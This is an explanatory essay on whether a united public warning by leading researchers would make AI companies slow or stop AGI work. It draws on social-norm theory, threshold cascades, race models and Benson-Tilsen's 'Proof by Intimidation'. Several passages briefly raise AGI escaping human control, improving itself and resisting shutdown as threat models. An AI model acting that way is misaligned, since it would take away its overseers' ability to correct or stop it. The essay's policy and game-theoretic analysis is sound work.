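# Would a Visible Body of Top Researchers Warning Against AGI Change What AI Developers Do?

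## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several large companies are trying to build one. Some researchers, including some who helped found the field, have publicly warned that AGI could lead to a permanent loss of human control or to human extinction. An expert warning, as used here, is a public statement by recognised researchers that a line of work is dangerous, whether or not they also ask for a halt. The dispute is over whether the companies would act differently if a large and visible share of the top researchers gave such a warning together.

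In its simplest form, the question is how a researcher at an AI company responds on learning that most of the people they respect, including old teachers and a few colleagues, think nobody should be doing the work. Perhaps they only become vaguer in conversation about what their job involves. Perhaps they ask to move to a safety team, or resign. If they resign, the company may fill the post within a month, or it may find that good candidates have become scarce. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, an essay on whether raising human intelligence would make AI less dangerous, tsvibt (2025) expects such a researcher to find it harder to keep up morale. Sceptics expect salaries and rival companies to matter more.

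### AGI and the companies trying to build it

People often explain AGI as "human-level AI". In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) objects that this leaves open which humans and which abilities. He proposes defining AGI as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks), each at or above the level of the most capable people. A chess program is highly competent but lacks generality, and a chatbot that can handle many subjects has little autonomy if a person must direct every step. Aguirre's definition is somewhat more demanding than "matches people at nearly all intellectual work", and forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend a good deal on which definition the forecaster uses.

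A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Aguirre imagines systems that run hundreds of times faster than a human mind and could replace whole companies or nations, whereas AGI would replace individual workers.

Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, and safety research makes them less dangerous. The two sometimes overlap, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. "AI developers" means both the companies that build the most capable models and the researchers and managers who work at them. A warning might influence these people without influencing the company, or the reverse.

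In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are some months behind. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI were all founded specifically to build AGI, and that Meta and Microsoft had since taken much the same path. For the four companies founded to build AGI, agreeing not to build it would mean giving up the purpose for which they exist, which is harder than withdrawing one of many products.

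### Norms and social cost

A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. The philosopher Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, illustrates how much norms depend on belief by imagining the last person alive on Earth. A broken chair would still be a chair, but the norm of telling the truth would be gone because nobody would be left to expect it.

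Bicchieri's account has three parts. The first is empirical expectations, a person's belief that enough of the relevant group follows the rule. The second is normative expectations, the belief that enough of the group thinks people ought to follow the rule, and may punish those who don't. The third is a conditional preference, which means that the person prefers to follow the rule if both expectations hold. How many people count as enough varies from one person to the next. A norm against building AGI would guide the researcher only if they believed that most people in their field turn such work down, and that most also think others should.

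The condition separates a social norm from a moral rule. Someone who regards building AGI as plainly wrong will refuse to do it whatever their colleagues do, and won't accept "everyone else was doing it" as an excuse. Bicchieri considers that excuse perfectly reasonable for breaking a social norm. A convention, such as which hand holds the fork, requires only that people believe others conform.

Persuading someone in private may therefore not change their behaviour. Bicchieri predicts that when people's personal beliefs conflict with normative expectations, they will follow the expectations. The psychological evidence on how strongly private attitudes influence action is mixed, but one finding cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) fits this prediction. Warner and DeFleur reported in 1969 that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed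 society expected, rather than on what they personally thought right.

Norms hold largely because a person or company that does what others condemn can lose respect, friendships, recruits or self-respect. Bicchieri lists ridicule, shaming and ostracism as penalties, along with gossip and blacklisting in working life. The person who imposes a penalty usually loses something too, as when a scientist ends a friendship because the friend joined an AI company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that such penalties work best in small groups whose members meet repeatedly and can see what the others are doing.

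Bicchieri uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to show how a norm can change a conflict of interest. Bicchieri starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by not cooperating with the other. The table applies Bicchieri's rankings to two AI companies, each of which can hold back or press on.

| What the companies do | Without a norm | With a norm of restraint |
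|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Second-best for both | Best for both |
| One holds back, its rival presses on | Worst for the one that holds back, best for the rival | Worst for the one that holds back, third-best for the rival |
| Both press on | Third-best for both | Second-best for both |

Without a norm, each company does better by pressing on, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, pressing on brings the best result instead of the second-best. If the rival presses on, pressing on too avoids the worst result. Both companies therefore press on and end up with their third choice, though both would have preferred mutual restraint. A norm penalizes a company that presses on alone, which lowers that result from best to third-best. Each company now does best by matching its rival, so both holding back and both pressing on are stable outcomes, and the norm makes mutual restraint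 possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Bicchieri assumes in her rankings that the penalty outweighs the gain. That assumption is disputed for AGI, because the first company to build it might gain more than any amount of disapproval could take away.

### Private doubts and public facts

A group can have a norm that hardly anyone in it likes. In pluralistic ignorance, people privately disagree with a practice but each thinks they are alone. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) recounts an everyday case that Miller and McFarland studied, in which nobody understands a lecture. Each student keeps quiet for fear of asking a stupid question, sees that no other hand is up, and concludes that everyone else has followed. Similarly, all the landlords interviewed in a 1972 study said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would.

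People make this mistake because they attribute their own silence to caution and other people's silence to agreement. A researcher with doubts at an AI company would see colleagues training the next model and could easily assume they have no doubts. Whether this happens at AI companies is an empirical question. People can also overestimate support for a view that is voiced often. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* recounts that students at Vassar College overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, because the most liberal people on campus were also the most vocal. A prominent group of researchers warning against AGI could therefore reveal a hidden majority or create the impression of one that does not exist.

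Correcting such a mistake can change behaviour. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The experimenters told half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The share choosing the service was 23 percent among men who had not been told the number and 9 percentage points higher among those who had, and the increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

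Three to five months later, Bursztyn and colleagues telephoned the men again. About 16 percent of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the others. Interviews had risen too, but the sample was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work. This is good evidence that people's beliefs about their peers can restrain what they do, but in this group a private majority already existed and the experimenters only had to reveal it. A man who signed his wife up gave no advantage to a neighbour who did not, whereas an AI company that holds back may give its competitors an advantage.

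A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose students have each heard that the instructor will be late, but may each think nobody else has heard. Once one student mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

Saying aloud what everyone already knows can make people act. In a puzzle from the same entry, two people at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy ones have wiped their faces. At the first ring neither moves, because each sees that the other is messy. Each then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face and would have wiped their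 own at the first ring. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Both had known from the start that somebody was messy, but neither knew that the other knew it until the cook announced it.

The psychologist Pinker argues in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge* that people do not have to work through endless chains of "I know that you know", because one conspicuous event is enough to show everyone what the others know, as when the boy in Andersen's story calls out that the emperor is naked. Unlike a hundred private conversations about the dangers of AGI, one statement with a hundred names on it is such an event, because its readers learn both what the signatories think and that their own colleagues have read it.

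Common knowledge can also make restraint harder. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help to harvest it. Both can see that whoever receives help first will have no reason to return it, so neither helps and part of both crops rots. A pause is likewise harder to start when it is common knowledge that every developer would gain by breaking it. Bicchieri argues that people will abandon a norm they dislike only if they trust the report of what others really think and also believe that the others are committed to changing what they do. A statement of opinion provides only the first, which is why campaigners against harmful customs have often used public pledges as well.

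### What warners ask for, and who they are

The mildest request is for caution, which means continuing development with more testing and safety research. A developer can sincerely agree to this and still build AGI.

Some people who warn against AGI ask for tools for a later slowdown, which are ways to measure and check AI development so that companies or governments could slow it in future and confirm that others had done the same. One of Aguirre's proposals, for example, is a standard system for reporting the computing power used to train and run large models, which developers could adopt without stopping any of their work.

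A moratorium is an agreed halt to a kind of work, for a set time or until a condition is met. A ban has no end date. Aguirre wants something close to a ban on AGI and superintelligence, with legal caps on computing power, but allows that humanity might one day choose to build such systems once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do it safely. Such a ban would resemble a very long moratorium, except that work would not resume just because a condition had been met. Someone would first have to secure a new decision to allow it.

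How companies responded to one request is weak evidence of how they would respond to a different one. Even if every company accepted a call for caution, they might reject a call for a ban, which would require them to give up far more.

The people giving the warning also differ. Outside experts, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, have never built the systems in question, and developers can answer them by pointing to that lack of experience. Developers can hardly say the same of founders of the field who have left the companies, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks and resigned from Google in 2023. They can still say that a founder's knowledge is going out of date, or that it is easy to condemn a career after completing it. People still building the technology know the newest systems and have the power to stop work on them, but they also have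 a product to sell and keep building it after they give their warning.

That last fact matters because, on Bicchieri's account, a norm needs both kinds of expectation. Hawking or Hinton could change what the researcher believes others approve of, but only other builders can change what the researcher sees builders do. A builder who gives a warning and keeps building is evidence that one can share the worry and stay in the job.

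### Three tests of a warning's effect

A warning may change what people say. Researchers might sign a statement, a chief executive might begin to speak of extinction, or a company might add a chapter on catastrophic risk to its published policies. Such statements can make action more likely by making private doubts public, but they require little sacrifice, and a company can make them without changing its plans.

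Changed conduct is harder to show. It means that a person or company makes a sacrifice they would not otherwise have made, such as refusing a project, leaving a job, delaying a release or stopping the training of a model. The gift card in Riyadh was a small test of this, because each man who signed his wife up gave up money to do it. Bursztyn and colleagues also had a comparison group, which historical cases seldom have. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a company that postponed a model after a warning did so because of the warning or because the model was not ready.

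The hardest test of a change in conduct is whether it lasts when someone defects, meaning that they continue or resume the work while others hold back. Bicchieri notes that in laboratory games that pit private gain against the common good, players tend to cooperate at first and then stop abruptly when they find that cooperating leaves them worse off. If three AI companies paused and then resumed a week after a fourth released a stronger model, their conduct would have changed only temporarily. A researcher who turned the work down faces the same test when someone else has taken the post, the model has been released anyway, and the company calls again with a better offer.

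## The case that a body of top researchers would make AGI harder to build

A researcher who has turned down one offer of AGI work is more likely to refuse a second, better offer if they can no longer find a respectable reason to accept. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who publishes online as tsvibt, argued in November 2025 that enough agreement against AGI among people more capable than its builders would remove such reasons. He called the argument "Proof by Intimidation", after a mathematicians' joke about proofs that an audience accepts because the speaker is too imposing to question.

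### How a researcher dismisses warnings

Benson-Tilsen begins with a capabilities researcher today who knows that many clever people consider AGI extremely dangerous. But the researcher is clever too, and knows how AI systems work, which many of the critics do not. The researcher can therefore easily dismiss the warnings as fear of an unfamiliar technology and go back to work without answering them. The researcher can also use this excuse to reassure colleagues.

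He then imagines a great many critics who are obviously smarter, clearer-thinking and more competent than the researcher, and who know more about AI. Almost all of them think that nobody should build AGI. The researcher can't dismiss them as less able or less informed, and can find hardly any experts who disagree with them. The researcher can then either examine their arguments or carry on while knowing that he has avoided them.

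Benson-Tilsen expects morale to become harder to keep up and the shared story that makes the work acceptable to become a reason against it, though he does not predict that the researcher will resign. Researchers would then find it harder to coordinate with each other and to act consistently over time. Building AGI takes years, and someone whose confidence in the work wavers may put off the hard problems and consider offers from other fields more seriously. Coordination between people might suffer in recruiting, where a manager who cannot explain to a candidate why the work is good may have to offer more money instead.

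The critics' agreement is evidence to the researcher that they are right, much as the same diagnosis from ten specialists is evidence to a patient who cannot follow their reasoning. The evidence is weaker if the critics copied their opinion from one another, so it matters that Benson-Tilsen imagines them working out the danger more or less independently. Their shared disapproval also hurts, even if they are wrong or copied one another, unless the researcher has stopped caring what they think.

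### What the argument owes to human intelligence amplification

"Proof by Intimidation" is the last of ten arguments in an essay defending human intelligence amplification. In a companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence amplification as any method of making living people more intelligent, or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise be. He is mainly interested in large gains, perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points. According to Mother Jones (2026), he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos. He had earlier spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2025 Doom Debates podcast interview, *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies*, he argued that people should stigmatize AGI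 development as they do gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more infectious or harmful.

"Proof by Intimidation" is part of his answer to several people who had asked whether a more intelligent population would simply contain more people able to build AGI. Some of the newly intelligent might join AI companies, but he expects that opinion would turn against the work because enough of the others would recognise the danger. In *New cause area*, another essay on the subject, he writes that he thinks amplification would reduce the risk overall but isn't sure.

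Amplification could not produce these critics soon. In a 2026 *FAQ* on the timing, Benson-Tilsen accepts that children born with edited genes would need 15 or 20 years to grow up, and that the method would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years. His argument can affect today's AI companies only if the critics are already adults.

Much of the argument still holds after that change. The steps from a lost excuse to lower morale do not depend on how the critics gained their ability, so today's most respected researchers could in principle fill the role. But amplification would have made the critics so much more capable that even a proud expert could not miss the difference. Some of the most capable people in the field now work at AI companies, and they may see eminent signatories as equals rather than superiors. They might still feel the disapproval, but they would have less reason to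 defer. Amplification was also supposed to create near-unanimity by adding many people who would each see the danger for themselves. Without it, present researchers must already agree, or someone has to persuade them.

Benson-Tilsen would like to see more disapproval, but doubts that it could stop AGI for a century, and suspects that finding a way to do so would take more brainpower than people now have. He is a little more hopeful about slowing AGI down, and allows in the *FAQ* that social and political pressure might considerably slow even exploratory research. Regulators can hardly detect such research, because people can do it on ordinary computers, whereas training a large model needs a data centre. Colleagues are more likely to know about it, which gives social pressure a possible advantage over law.

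### Would abler leaders stop by themselves?

Benson-Tilsen also argues that most leaders of capabilities research would stop, even without social pressure, if they understood that AGI would kill them, because they do not want everyone to die. More intelligent leaders, he reasons, would understand this more easily. He compares them to someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight and who, on seeing the first thousand cases of a new disease, knows at once how frightened to be, and how soon. Similarly, an abler research leader might grasp how quickly an AGI could improve itself and why nobody could be sure of shutting it down.

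He concedes that very clever people also deceive themselves, and refers to Sinclair's Razor, named after Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. But he replies that self-deception has limits. People can easily talk themselves out of worrying about something abstract that may happen in 20 years, but they very rarely jump off a roof in the sincere belief that they can fly. Knowledge can also make an invisible danger feel close. Someone who understands how infection works will recoil from a needle when they learn it has just been in the arm of a person with HIV, even though they cannot see the virus.

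The comparison with the needle assumes a lot. Doctors have seen many infections, and nobody profits from believing that dirty needles are safe. But nobody has yet seen an AGI escape human control, and research leaders' fortunes and reputations depend on the belief that it won't happen. A cleverer leader might see the danger sooner, or might find a more convincing reason to ignore it. "Proof by Intimidation" is less exposed to this problem because the critics it describes aren't paid to build AGI. They have less reason to deceive themselves, so their judgment can count against the leader's.

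### Restraint without a treaty

Three years earlier, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) had argued more broadly that people can decline to build a dangerous technology. Katja Grace was writing for AI Impacts, a research group. In her experience, people who worried about AI dismissed slowing it down almost without discussion. They assumed that economic forces make every valuable technology inevitable, and that only an agreement binding the whole world could prevent this.

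Grace replies to the first assumption with a list of technologies that she estimates have great economic value but advanced far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues the genetic modification of humans, although it might make a country more competitive and no explicit international agreement forbids it. Grace also thinks profit motivates people less than is commonly supposed, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

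These cases support Grace's claim that valuable technologies are not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about expert warnings. In the strep A case a regulator had the legal power to say no, and penicillin was delayed by neglect rather than restraint. None of the three involved a group of researchers shaming its own members out of profitable work.

On the second assumption, Grace points out that people coordinate all the time without agreements. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody benefits from it. Few people wear Victorian dress in the street, even if they find it more beautiful than modern clothes, because it would look strange. Rules about what people may say in public can spread even when only a minority agrees with the reasons for them, because people fear being condemned if they don't condemn offenders. If every builder believed AGI would kill them, they would avoid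 building it for the same reason people avoid eating sand: they wouldn't benefit. If only some believed it, AGI would be more like the other two cases, and widespread concern could put off people who don't share it by making the work look bad.

Grace expects broad condemnation to influence many separate decisions, including job choices, laboratory policies and national laws. She suggests helping researchers stop together if they think their own work might kill everyone. In her experience, many people already accept the argument but have not yet acted on it. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence for this.

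The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, also writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that if everyone coordinated perfectly, the world would not strictly need to solve the technical problem of controlling AGI. People could simply avoid any experiment that risked creating an uncontrolled one. But he sees companies and countries with separate interests in a dangerous race, far from perfect coordination.

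### How refusals spread, or fail to

If researchers decide partly by watching one another, a few refusals might set off many more. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) worked out when this happens. He gives each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person, who then acts too. His main example is a riot, but he intended the model for any choice between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on what others do, such as whether to strike.

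Suppose that 100 engineers at an AI company are each deciding whether to refuse to work on the next model. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must refuse before they will, and the thresholds are all different, running from 0 to 99. The engineer with a threshold of 0 refuses first, which is enough for the engineer with a threshold of 1 to refuse. The engineer with a threshold of 2 then joins them, and this continues until all 100 have refused.

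If the engineer with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same, only the first engineer would refuse, because nobody would be willing to be second. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. An outsider would probably describe the original group as deeply opposed to the work and the changed one as content with it, although the two are almost identical. Granovetter therefore warns against inferring people's attitudes from what a crowd does.

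The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the proportion of the group that has refused by step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the refusals stop spreading when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered group this happens immediately. One percent have refused, and only one percent have a threshold of one percent or less.

The result also holds for a less artificial spread of thresholds. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, no more than about six people act. Just above that figure, nearly everyone does. A warning that made a few engineers much more willing to refuse could therefore lead to more refusals than one that made every engineer slightly more uneasy.

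In the altered group of 100, a warning would only need to persuade one of the two engineers with a threshold of 2 to follow a single refusal, and all 100 would eventually refuse. It also matters who refuses. Granovetter describes a person with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd of 100 where 48 have acted. That person would normally stay out. But suppose 20 of the crowd are their friends, 15 of those friends have acted, and each friend counts as much as two strangers. The weighted share who have acted is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so they join. An engineer might similarly ignore dozens of resignations elsewhere but follow an old teacher or the person at the next desk.

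Thresholds also depend on what a person stands to lose. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to be slower to strike than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose visa depends on the job would wait longer than a famous researcher whom several universities would hire.

These cascades are fragile. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, nobody will be willing to start in 37 percent of them. In another 14 percent, exactly one person will start and nobody will be willing to act second. A failed protest at one company would therefore be poor evidence that its staff were happy. Granovetter also mentions a "reverse bandwagon", in which a few people drop out, others who depended on their numbers follow, and the action collapses. Refusals might collapse this way after some of the engineers accepted a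 better offer.

The model treats the engineers' thresholds as fixed and leaves out the employer's response. A company could raise pay as soon as the first few left, or hire replacements. In the model, every engineer also sees every refusal, but in practice colleagues can't tell that someone who resigns with a vague farewell message has refused. Signing a public statement has separate, probably lower, thresholds, so all 100 engineers might sign a warning, one after another, while only one refuses the work.

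### How high the social cost must be

Granovetter distrusted models that reduce a crowd to a two-player game, because they assume everyone in the crowd has the same preferences. This is less of a problem when the players are companies, since each has a management that can decide for the whole company. We need numbers instead of Bicchieri's rankings to work out how large the penalty for continuing alone must be.

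Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause or race towards AGI. If both pause, each receives 3. If one races while the other pauses, the racer receives 4 and the other 0. If both race, each receives 2. Racing also brings a social penalty, *k*, measured in the same units. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

| What the companies do | Payoff to a company that pauses | Payoff to a company that races |
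|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | none races |
| One pauses, the other races | 0 | 4 − *k* |
| Both race | none pauses | 2 − *k* |

When *k* is below 1, disapproval doesn't change what either company does. If its rival pauses, a company gets more than 3 by racing. If its rival races, it gets more than 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Both companies therefore still race, though their leaders may feel worse about it and may say so in public.

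When *k* is between 1 and 2, each company does best to match its rival. At *k* = 1.5, racing against a company that has paused yields 2.5, less than the 3 from pausing too, while racing against a racer yields 0.5, more than the 0 from pausing. Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. A company does better to pause if it believes its rival will pause with a probability above 2 − *k*. That means it must be more than 80 percent confident at *k* = 1.2, but only more than 20 percent confident at *k* = 1.8. In this range, a visible agreement could lead both companies to pause by giving each grounds for confidence that the other will. Stronger disapproval would reduce the confidence they need.

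Once *k* is above 2, pausing is best whatever the rival does, and the companies no longer need to trust each other.

This last result holds only if critics still disapprove when both companies race. If they accepted the excuse that everyone else was racing too, as Bicchieri's account of social norms would allow, *k* would disappear from the bottom row of the table. A company would then always get 2 from racing against a rival that was also racing, and mutual racing would remain stable however severely people condemned a company that raced alone.

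Grace had already published a game with a similar structure, in which fear of AI takes the place of social cost. Each of two players has ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. But if anyone builds, both players have a 50 percent chance of losing everything together. Building alone therefore loses one unit on average, so neither player has a reason to start. If the other player builds, joining in loses six on average and holding back loses ten, so building is better. Each player should again do what the other does. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent.

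An expert warning could therefore restrain a company by convincing its leaders that the danger is greater than they thought, by increasing the social penalty for building, or both. In Grace's game, a player who puts the chance of disaster at 30 percent still expects to gain three units by building alone. Adding a social penalty of more than three units would be enough to stop them.

Grace also built a more detailed model in a spreadsheet, in which players divide their effort between capabilities and safety. In one example, the chance that an unsafe AGI destroys everything is only 7 percent and the rival is racing as hard as it can. The player still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's AGI safer. Grace does not think her models are very good, but they show that having a rival who races is not enough to make racing the sensible choice.

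### Four premises

For all this to restrain AI companies, the leading experts must first agree. Benson-Tilsen's researcher loses the excuse only when respected dissenters are so rare that citing one looks desperate. Whether today's researchers are anywhere near that level of agreement is an empirical question.

For the warning to work, the builders must also respect the people who give it. Builders who regard the critics as out of date, or as enemies, can look to each other for approval instead. Grace discusses the fear that campaigning for a slowdown would turn AI researchers against the people who worry about safety. She answers that many AI researchers share the worry and none of them wants to destroy the world, so asking them for caution is a form of cooperation. Her answer is more convincing for private conversation than for public shaming, which strong social pressure would probably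 involve.

Disapproval must also affect every serious builder. Both companies in the game above had the same *k*, but disapproval may most affect the companies that were already the most careful.

Finally, the social penalty for racing must be large compared with the reward. Benson-Tilsen observes in his second essay that large sums of money tend to overpower weak or medium stigma. In the *FAQ* he presumes that many people who advance AI capabilities want money, power or status, and would find a new justification if they lost the promise of abundance for humanity. In the game, if racing alone brought 40 instead of 4, the social penalty would have to exceed 37 before mutual pausing became stable. At any penalty between 2 and 37, each company would want to pause if its rival raced and to race if its rival paused, so the stable outcome would be one company pausing while the other went on to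 build AGI.

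## The case that money and rivalry would outweigh disapproval

AI companies have grown quickly during years of public warnings that their work might kill everyone. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen treats this growth as evidence against his own hopes. People still go into large-scale AI work after hearing the warnings. He thinks a new generation of unusually intelligent children, who would hear the same warnings and see the same salaries, might do the same.

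He wrote the essay to collect every reason he could find why human intelligence amplification might make AI more dangerous. He considers many of them false or misleading as stated, though some give him real pause. The reasons about money and stigma apply equally to today's researchers.

### Research that is hard to shame

Benson-Tilsen places AGI research on a spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". In Red research, companies scale up ideas that already work, with huge training runs, high salaries and a lot of publicity. In Blue research, people explore new ideas. He thinks Red research is more likely at any given moment to set off runaway self-improvement by an AI, while Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

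Large-scale research is easier for regulators to find, but the people doing it are harder to shame because the money on offer tends to outweigh mild disapproval. The same money helps companies lobby against regulation. Exploratory research pays less, so disapproval is more likely to influence the people who do it. If this is right, disapproval has the least effect on the companies now closest to AGI.

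He adds that society seldom rewards people for benefits that are distant and shared. A researcher who leaves an AI company loses a salary immediately, and if leaving helps avert a disaster, the colleagues who stayed benefit just as much. Persuasion is also slow, because people need time to understand a danger and to start acting on the values they profess.

The companies' growth is weaker evidence than it seems that money and rivalry would outweigh disapproval. Nobody knows how many more people would have joined the companies without the warnings, and the experts may never have been united enough for their disapproval to be strong. The growth fits Benson-Tilsen's claim about mild disapproval, but it is little evidence of how developers would respond to the near-unanimous condemnation he imagines in "Proof by Intimidation".

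### How rivals trade safety for speed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. An anonymous expert who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects companies to release models even when they know internally that serious harm is probable, and compares them to carmakers and chemical companies. If that is correct, managers would already know about the dangers researchers were warning of.

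*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far this pressure could push teams that fully understand the danger. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

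A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

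*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. It rises with the number of teams and with their hostility, and it falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting (a high *μ*).

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

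| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous too, but it makes the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a large field seldom has a weak winner.

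These teams would learn nothing from an expert warning, since they already know the exact odds of disaster and cut precautions anyway. A warning might still help by making them less hostile to one another or by driving some of them out. But when no team knows its own capability or any rival's, going from five fully hostile teams to four lowers the risk only from 80 to 75 percent. In the model, no team can decline to build, which is the choice that matters most to people who want a halt. Each team also sets its safety level only once, so it cannot respond if a rival becomes more careful.

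*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies two firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology and can see each other stop. When the danger is small compared with the profits, each firm carries on whatever the other does. When it is large, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too, a preference that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both expressed in January 2026. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows its rival is rational, neither develops the technology past a certain point, because the first to stop can count on the other to follow.

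Knowledge about rivals therefore makes this race safer, whereas it usually makes the race in *Racing to the precipice* more dangerous. The results differ because these firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. They also need trust, because when news of a stop arrives late and each firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop, both race until the disaster happens. A warning that convinced both firms of the danger would give them a reason to stop together, but would not by itself make either firm trust the other.

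Real people in a simplified race also paid close attention to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), volunteers played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent.

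The opponent's last move was a better guide. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it, and players who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in an exploratory analysis, after the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Also, a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Still, the results suggest that developers might respond more to a rival holding back than to a higher estimate of the danger.

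### When the most optimistic builder decides

Even if companies cared nothing for profit, one of them could build something that most of them thought harmful. When each can act alone, the outcome depends on whichever is most optimistic about the results. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia for hunting in 1859. Many other people could have done this and had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

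Suppose that building AGI would in truth be harmful, with a value to the world of −1. Each of several companies estimates that value with an independent error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company builds only if its estimate is above zero, so it has to err upwards by more than 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* companies builds is

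*P* = 1 − 0.84^*N*.

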